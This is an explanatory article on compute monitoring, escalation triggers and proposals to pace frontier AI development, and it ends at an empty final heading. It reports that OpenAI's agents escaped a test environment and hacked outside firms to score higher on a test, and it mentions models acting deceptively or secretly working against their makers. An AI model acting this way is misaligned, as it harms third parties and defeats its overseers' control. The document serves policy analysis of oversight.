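# Compute monitoring and escalation triggers agreed in advance for frontier AI development

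## What would be monitored, and what a trigger is

Compute monitoring with escalation triggers is a proposal for governments and AI companies to track the computing power ("compute") used to build the most capable AI models, along with other signs of progress, and to agree in advance which measurements would trigger a review or a restriction. It applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The proposal's supporters do not all want to slow AI development now, but they want the means to do so in place before anyone has to decide in a hurry.

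### Training compute and the chips behind it

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers. During training, computers feed data through the model and adjust those numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. Running the trained model to answer a question is called inference, and it leaves the numbers unchanged. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but large services answer so many questions that inference already used most of the world's AI compute by 2024 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

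The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10 trillion trillion steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes statistics on AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest run it knows of, which trained the model Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so there may well be larger runs.

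A run of that size needs a great many chips, and simple multiplication gives an idea of how many:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a common data-centre chip, as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. It assumes that the main phase of training uses 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. At 30 per cent, a single chip would need about 53,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4, and 200,000 chips would need a little over three months. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long a company had access to them can use the same formula to put a ceiling on the training compute without seeing the model.

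The chips have to exchange results constantly while they work, so companies usually pack them together in data centres. These are hard to miss because the largest draw as much power as a small city, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, with capacity doubling about every seven months.

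Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time, whereas anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model. Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

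However, counting buildings is less reliable than counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips from the factory onwards, because a developer could link many separate clusters of 5,000 chips each, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have the power capacity to host clusters of that size. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. Even a full inventory of the hardware would therefore not show how it was being used at a given time.

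### Automated AI research

That gap matters more as AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In automated AI research, AI systems write the code, propose and run experiments, and judge the results. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divided this work into two skills. One is software engineering, where the length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. The other is "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, for which the evidence is thinner. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that the whole process will run without people by 2028.

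Frontier AI development is hard to follow from outside, partly because a big training run is only the most visible piece of the work. According to Epoch AI's analysis, final training runs make up a minority of what developers spend on research computing. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which can yield algorithms that get more capability out of the same chips. If AI systems find such improvements quickly, a company's models can get much better while its data centres look the same on a satellite image. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if regulators delay only the training runs, software improvements accumulate unused, and the next run they permit may produce a sudden jump in capability.

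The other difficulty is that the public may never have seen the systems doing the research. IFP lists what outsiders would need to know, including how large a task the company hands to its AI systems, how often a person reviews the work, and how far the internal models are ahead of the ones on sale. Companies disclose most of this voluntarily and in part, or not at all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of how five large developers divide their computing among research, training and inference, but an estimate is a weak basis for ordering a company to stop something.

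### Indicators, triggers and escalation

An indicator is a quantity that someone monitors for signs of danger, such as training compute or a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A trigger is a reading of an indicator, fixed in advance, that starts a stated escalation procedure. The steps of that procedure go in order from notice through review to restriction.

A hypothetical agreement might require any developer whose training run passes 10^27 FLOP to report it to a government office within a week. Outside testers would then have thirty days to find out whether the finished model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network without human help. If it can, the developer could not start its next large run until it had added safeguards and the model had passed a second test. Otherwise, the agreement would require nothing further for that model.

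In this example, the indicator is training compute, the trigger is 10^27 FLOP, and the escalation procedure consists of the report, the test and the halt. The test has a pass mark, so it is a further trigger within the procedure. A developer that crosses the compute threshold must submit a report and undergo a month of testing, but has to halt only if the test is failed. The threshold determines who gets tested, so using it doesn't require believing that a run of 10^27 FLOP is dangerous in itself.

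The agreement also commits the parties in advance to a step they may be tempted to avoid later, once the company has a valuable model. Proposals differ a good deal in how tightly they bind the parties. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, failed tests lead to a pause. IFP's proposal is looser. It wants a US government office to draw up thresholds for automated AI research, but crossing one would only start the consideration of moving staff and chips into safety work and products. IFP says explicitly that it is not asking anyone to commit to carrying out the plan.

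### Monitoring is not slowing down

Much of the public argument runs together monitoring, monitoring with triggers, and a decision to slow down.

Under monitoring alone, companies report or inspectors count, but nobody has promised to act on the results. For example, the US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Lifland's proposed disclosures are also monitoring alone. A company would regularly report how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the report. Triggers add a promise about what happens when a measurement reaches a given level. A system with triggers could run for years without delaying any model if no measurement reached that level.

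A developer can also decide to slow down without monitors or triggers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic decided to postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided to require better security and alignment (roughly, a model's reliability in doing what its makers intend) than it then had. Nobody outside Anthropic had agreed to that standard beforehand, and no procedure obliged the company to apply it.

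Disclosure and pacing are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Lifland supports disclosure because it could lead to pacing, and says that frontier developers should begin pacing as soon as possible. A reader who opposes any slowdown therefore has some reason to scrutinize a monitoring proposal from a supporter of pacing, even though the disclosures alone would not restrict anything.

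Pacing here means deliberately delaying the development of AI of a given capability. Conditional pacing applies only when a stated condition holds, such as a test result or a risk estimate above a limit, while unconditional pacing applies regardless. Lifland's example of unconditional pacing is a rule that companies may spend no more than 10 per cent of their compute on AI research while AI is rapidly improving AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, includes another example, a waiting period of perhaps nine months after training during which a company may not use a model for AI research, however well the model behaves in tests. One of the group's conditional options is a ceiling on assessed risk, under which a company with a convincing safety argument could go ahead at full speed. Lifland also describes a middle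 case, in which officials tighten or loosen the limits according to what they see, without a rule written beforehand.

Conditional pacing relies on triggers, but unconditional pacing needs monitoring just as much. A 10 per cent cap achieves little if a company can do the forbidden research on hidden compute, meaning chips or computing use that the monitors do not know about.

People who endorse "pacing" may be endorsing quite different things. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, but AI Futures Project's options include a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models. IFP calls the term vague, and under its own definition a "paced" industry might still improve its models much faster than today's industry does.

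### From the 2023 pause letter to Pacing the Frontier

The first widely known demand of this sort was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called for new regulators to track large pools of computing power, but this oversight was to be built alongside the pause, and no condition had to be met before the pause began. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that the moratorium calls of that time were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. Yet in a survey it cites, 93 per cent of the 51 experts thought that labs should pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

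The labs did not pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The question came back in the summer of 2026 because automated AI research had begun to look close and because OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development".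 IFP points out that neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

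The text does not call for any pause, set a date, threshold or limit on compute, or mention triggers. Having governments and companies write down thresholds in advance is one way to make its very general request specific, and IFP's report of the following month is an attempt to do this.

The signers wanted help building the tools to slow AI development, should that ever become necessary, as Nolan (2026) correctly reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some early coverage missed this distinction, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

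The letter's page listed 1,171 names at an early stage, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August. According to a tally from the first evening, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. But the signers were unusually senior. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

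The signers disagreed about what the tools are for. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Both could sign because the letter left open whether and when to use the tools. By September Amodei had gone further than the letter, arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models.

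## The case for building monitoring and triggers before deciding to slow down

The July letter's signers could agree on the tools for a slowdown without agreeing on the slowdown itself. Several writers, one of them well before the letter, have argued for building such tools before settling that question. They think that AI development may one day have to slow down, that the tools for doing it well take a long time to build, and that little is lost if nobody ever uses them.

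### Agreeing on a condition

An early version of the idea was a set of promises by AI companies about their own models. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". If Y isn't ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability, which is a trigger whose indicator is what the model can do.

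The main example of a tripwire is a model that could coach an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives this person more than about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this help. It would also have to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not even keep the model.

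Testers can't let amateurs release a weapon to see whether a model helps them, so they mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is presumably far from the tripwire. Developers can also leave a margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and the company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would flag a model before it became dangerous.

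A commitment to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches an agreed capability appeals to people with opposite forecasts. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away expects strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests. A company can also estimate when its models will reach that capability and hire security staff by then.

The compromise may be less stable than it looks, because sceptics who have little reason to argue over the wording of a condition while it seems remote will have a strong reason to do so once test results come close to meeting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions someone might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their makers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development went on. Nobody signed those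 conditions in 2020, so the example relies on hindsight, but it is some reason to write conditions down early, before people get used to the behaviour.

Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and wants regulation to take over once companies have learned what works, perhaps two years after the paper appeared. The paper warns against assuming that the method will be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had already adopted the framework the paper recommends.

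### A national plan for automated AI research

IFP's August 2026 report applies the if-then form to automated AI research. It first checks the three claims it finds in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response.

The first claim has the most evidence. Besides the trends in coding and research taste, IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own measurements showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Even full automation might only keep the existing trend going, if scarce compute and diminishing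 returns offset the extra research effort.

On the second claim, IFP considers the risks plausible but hard to evaluate. Means of attack, especially in biology, might improve faster than defences. Models might improve faster than companies' ability to control them. One company might get so far ahead that it gained dangerous economic or political power.

IFP says that whether the third claim holds depends on how the pacing works. Under IFP's definition of pacing, analysts first set thresholds for the research activities likely to pose severe risks. The government then encourages a developer that exceeds a threshold to shift resources into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. As illustrations rather than proposed thresholds, IFP mentions an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely deployed encryption system, and misbehaving models causing more than a set amount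 of harm.

Since nobody knows whether such a plan will be necessary, IFP sets five criteria for measures to take now. They should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
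- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

About half of the report's 23 recommendations concern monitoring or verification. IFP wants companies to publish far more about how they automate research, but opposes a law forcing them to. It wants Congress to legislate on risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used internally. The report also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside the frontier companies. Another Commerce Department office would keep a registry of AI chips, and intelligence agencies would look for large stocks of chips abroad.

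The most detailed recommendations concern technology for checking what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets. IFP thinks the US government could already enforce limits at home through the threat of legal action. But an agreement with China would need proof that both sides were complying, which today would require intrusive inspections or switching data centres off. Without better tools, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing". By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on these tools.

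IFP therefore proposes that CAISI and the industry set up a consortium to pay for shared test hardware, prizes and a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. In the most ambitious contest, each team would get a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The Pentagon's research agency would run its own programme, as it did with Project Vela to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Meanwhile, diplomats would discuss with China which methods each side might accept.

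Most of these proposals easily meet IFP's third criterion, because incident reports and better knowledge of foreign chip stocks are useful even if AI research is never automated. It is harder to judge whether they meet the fifth. IFP asks for no new power to halt training, but a later Congress could easily give that power to an office with staff inside every frontier company and a direct line to senior officials.

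### Options that expire

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments won't always be able to build monitoring and triggers, because some developments would take away their ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. This is a reason to build them now rather than wait for clearer evidence.

The argument starts from what restraint would require. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, assumes an international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold. States would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. People could keep using existing models. The scheme depends on the difference in scale between training a frontier model, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and running one, which takes only a few. Governments have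 a much better chance of monitoring the large clusters than of finding every small one.

Restraint therefore gets much harder if governments lose track of the chips, if developers can train dangerous models on small clusters, or if a dangerous model already exists. Barnett adds political developments as a fourth group.

Governments could lose track of chips if people smuggle them or if states stockpile them ahead of an expected ban. New chips would also become harder to track if production spread beyond today's few factories.

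The compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need 10,000 in about two years at the low end of that range, or in about seven months at the high end. Developers are also getting better at training across separate clusters, each of which might look harmless to an inspector.

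Once a dangerous model exists, even if its developer never releases it, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

The political developments include growing dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies, states refusing inspections, and war between the United States and China.

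Barnett lists 15 such pathways and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, wholly new training methods, and a dangerous model being developed, being released, or escaping to operate on its own. Lost hardware is difficult but not impossible to recover, and a state that refuses inspections can change its mind. Nobody can say beforehand how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will first be able to drive dangerous research by itself. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a signal that may come too late.

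The paper recommends five preparations:

- locate existing chips, and require new ones to report where they are;
- keep chip production concentrated, through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- develop monitoring that can tell training from the running of finished models;
- make developers report capabilities, incidents and hardware, possibly to resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants;
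- start exchanging information with China about data centres and AI progress.

These steps suit the hardware and political problems better than they suit the five changes that Barnett considers nearly irreversible. None of the steps would stop algorithms from improving, and capability reports would at best warn a government that a dangerous model was coming. The steps may keep restraint possible for longer, but not indefinitely.

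Barnett's reasoning is also a problem for if-then commitments. A tripwire test on a finished model can only detect a danger that already exists, and by then restraint has become much harder. A trigger would have to go off well before the dangerous capability arrives, so the size of the safety margin matters a lot. Barnett's reasoning also conflicts with IFP's position. IFP wants existing AI to spread quickly through the economy, but Barnett counts society's dependence on AI among the things that would make restraint harder.

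### Restrictions made in a hurry

A government without a good way to slow AI development may use a bad one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicts that both Congress and the White House could soon be willing to constrain AI progress, with or without an agreement with China. Leicht expects politicians to ask for a clever way to do this. If nobody has one, Leicht expects them to close one or two labs, ban the release of new models, order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, or tell chief executives that AI may no longer improve itself.

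Leicht wants people to work out three alternatives beforehand: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. But most of the available methods are nearly unworkable at present, and limits on inputs look easy to game, which makes preparation more urgent and its success less certain. Leicht also argues that AI enthusiasts have the most to fear from a panicked crackdown that comes close to nationalising the industry, and that a moderate slowdown might spare them one.

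Slow lawmaking adds to the worry. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe how laws adapt too slowly to keep up with technology. They consider the case for maximizing governments' options "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible. Leicht writes that a bill may take longer to pass than a company takes to produce its next generation of models.

Recent events support the prediction only in part. IFP reports that New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres and that fourteen states are considering moratoriums. These blunt measures would hold back useful services along with risky research. But many objectors just don't want a data centre near their homes, and a plan for pacing AI research would not have satisfied them. A closer example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose deployment the US government restricted because of its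 hacking ability. IFP thinks better cyber defences would have made the restriction unnecessary. The episode suggests that officials will act when a capability alarms them, though they might have done the same if they had had a written plan.

### Why not decide when the time comes?

A government could build the monitoring and draft the plans but still decide each case on its merits. Economists have a well-known argument against keeping this freedom. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always does what is best in the current situation can get worse results than one that follows a rule.

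Their simplest example is a flood plain where, on balance, nobody should build houses. The government announces that it will never pay for flood protection there. But once houses are built, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so a sensible government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. A law against building there prevents this. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

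In the two-period version, x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in each period, p₂ for the government's policy in the second period, and S for how well society does. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, so the government chooses p₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

The best advance plan makes a longer sum equal zero:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

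The added term measures how the expected policy changes what people do beforehand. On the flood plain, it represents the houses people build because they expect dams. The two choices are the same only if people don't react to the expected policy, or if their reaction makes no difference to society.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause the problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied their Nobel prize, adds that the problem arises even if the government and its citizens want the same thing.

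As Barnett notes, companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI capabilities will keep growing, and each one raises the cost of a later restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government promises to halt any model that fails a safety test. Safeguards would cost the developer 10, and a halt would cost it 40. The developer skips the safeguards, and the finished model fails the test. A halt would now cost society 50, while the expected harm from letting the model run is 30, so an official acting in the public interest lets it run. The developer skipped the safeguards because it foresaw this decision. If the law had made the halt automatic, the developer would have spent the 10 and no halt would have been necessary.

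Officials see a lot to lose from a halt even when nobody lobbies them, and pressure from investors, customers and the military makes them see even more. A trigger written into law beforehand helps with both problems, provided officials can't easily set it aside.

That condition is demanding. IFP's guidelines are deliberately non-binding, so a developer could discount them as it would a promise. Karnofsky accepts escape clauses that let a company drop its commitment if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Time inconsistency is therefore an argument for something stricter than either IFP or Karnofsky asks for at this stage, and the argument holds only if companies and governments would actually comply.

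Kydland and Prescott note that a rule can allow for uncertainty by making policy depend on things the government can observe, as a trigger does. The experience of central banks is somewhat encouraging. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces many of their reforms since the early 1990s to this research, and thinks the reforms arguably helped keep inflation low. But central banks had an established measure of inflation. If a government commits to the wrong indicator of danger from AI, a binding rule may do harm that an official with discretion would have avoided.

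### When preparation pays

A small calculation brings these arguments together. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that preparation costs 5, that an unprepared slowdown loses 100, and that a prepared one loses 40. Let p be the chance that a slowdown becomes necessary. The expected loss is 100p without preparation and 5 + 40p with it, so preparation pays if

100p > 5 + 40p, or p > 5/60, which is about 8 per cent.

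Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could accept that. But a mechanism for restricting AI may also fall into the wrong hands. Officials might use it to punish a company they dislike, or large developers might turn it against smaller ones. If m is the expected loss from misuse (its probability multiplied by the damage), preparation pays only if p exceeds (5 + m)/60. With damage of 100 in each case, the threshold rises quickly:

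| Chance of misuse | Expected loss from misuse (m) | Preparation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8% |
| 5% | 5 | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 25% |
| 25% | 25 | 50% |
| 55% | 55 | never |

Having the mechanism might also make governments more likely to impose unnecessary slowdowns. If the chance of a slowdown is 10 per cent without preparation, the advantage of preparing disappears once preparation raises that chance to 12.5 per cent, even with no other misuse.

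Barnett's argument, by contrast, implies a lower threshold. If an unprepared government could not slow AI down at all, the loss might be 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold would then fall to 5/960, or about 0.5 per cent, and a misuse term of 25 would raise it only to about 3 per cent.

The budgets are modest. IFP asks for $84 million a year for CAISI and estimates that an ideal cluster for testing verification tools might cost tens of millions. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely misuse is and how large the disaster would be, and the likelihood of misuse depends on what a government builds. An official can do little damage with a registry of chips but a lot with a standing power to halt training, so someone who sees a 15 per cent chance of needing a slowdown could consistently support the registry and oppose the power.

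## The case for limiting development now instead of waiting for a trigger

Preparing now and deciding later works only if the later decision comes in time. Some people doubt that it will, and want limits before any trigger is met. They disagree about how strict the limits should be. The AI Futures Project would restrict how American companies divide their compute. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international ban on large training runs. Amodei wants the industry to slow down without stopping.

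### Four ways to slow AI down

AI Futures Project wrote its August proposals in about a week after the employees' letter, and calls them tentative. The proposals are meant to lower the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes power from it. The group thinks the US government could impose limits today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make them cheaper and more effective. It lists four options, from the simplest to the most demanding, and suggests working through them roughly in that order but using only one of the second and third.

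The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until it is possible to enforce rules that allow some training.

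The second option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. That would be a drastic change for a company like the illustrative one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which uses 64 per cent for capabilities research and 19 per cent for customers.

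An auditor would struggle to enforce the safety share directly, because a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on that share, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used it to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could use too. However, companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting the share at about 5 per cent, so that little is lost if companies misuse all of it, and raising it to 25 per cent once the rules work.

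A company could also get around the limit on the customer share by having a customer generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Officials would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

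The third option is the nine-month waiting period before new models can be used for AI research. If a model secretly worked against its makers, the waiting period would delay any interference with the training of its successor. The public would also get to use new models first. The rule has the largest effect if AI is about to speed up its own development, so someone who doubts this would give up little by accepting the rule.

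Under the fourth option, outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would set a maximum, for example 1 per cent a month. This is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each take a 1 per cent risk every month, and the risks are independent, the total after 17 months is

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40 per cent.

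The group's own example sets a limit at about that level. The group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk, and that the United States could reduce this to 40 per cent without falling behind China. It calls the resulting limit "enormously high", and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In August, the group thought a well-run risk cap would be the best of the four, because a company could go fast whenever it had good evidence that this was safe. It still put the cap last because so much depends on having assessors who are competent and can withstand pressure from the companies. An official could also use the assessors' judgements to punish a disliked company, and no one could prove bias. A minimum share of compute is the same number for every company, which makes corruption easier to detect.

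The group has since become less enthusiastic about caps based on assessed risk. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under strong pressure to let development continue. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. The group now prefers a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, and Larsen and Dean use 15 per cent in their main estimate.

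### When to begin

AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the milestone it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Waiting until then would still be a plan that depends on a trigger, and the group gives several reasons not to rely on that plan.

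People may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has already passed more dangerous ones. Companies don't dismiss all their engineers at once, and a developer with a valuable model will have a strong incentive to say that its engineers are still essential. The government may also change its mind while it waits.

Starting early also gives officials and auditors practice. Nobody has run a publication rule for safety research, for example, and its exceptions would probably need several revisions. The group therefore wants a trial in which companies devote 5 to 20 per cent of their compute to published safety work. It expects an early limit to set a precedent that makes later limits easier to impose, though a clumsy first attempt might discredit the next one.

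There are also reasons to wait. An early limit lengthens the period before Automated Coder more than the period after it, so it helps less if most of the danger comes later. It might also use up some of the American lead over China.

After weighing these considerations in August, some members of the group thought that starting aggressive pacing at once would clearly be good on balance, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. They disagreed partly because they expected Automated Coder at different times. All of them wanted to start a moderate trial immediately.

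By December the group's public position was firmer. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race to superintelligence, and then only as slowly as the competition allows.

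### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for an international halt. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

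The ban would apply far below today's frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took four to five times the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. They also expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms will let a run of that size produce a more capable model. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate they cite, a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six years would produce a model as capable as one trained with Grok 4's compute today.

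The agreement therefore also bans research into better general-purpose training methods. Steady progress would give some warning, but a single invention might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

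The first version of the paper gave its limits on compute only as examples, and governments could change them during negotiations or after the agreement took effect. An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can respond quickly.

Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about 24 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and nearly seven years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

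Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait and pause later, because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They also argue that restraint gets much harder once a dangerous model exists, a point their co-author Barnett later developed. They add that large secret state-run data centres probably don't exist yet, but governments may start building them once they understand what superintelligence would mean for their power.

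The plan has major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposes costs on industry, and creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think racing towards superintelligence would be worse on all the risks that matter most to them, including authoritarianism, because the winner might gain unrivalled power. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These first steps would be quite similar to the monitoring that people with much milder aims support.

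### What the extra time is for

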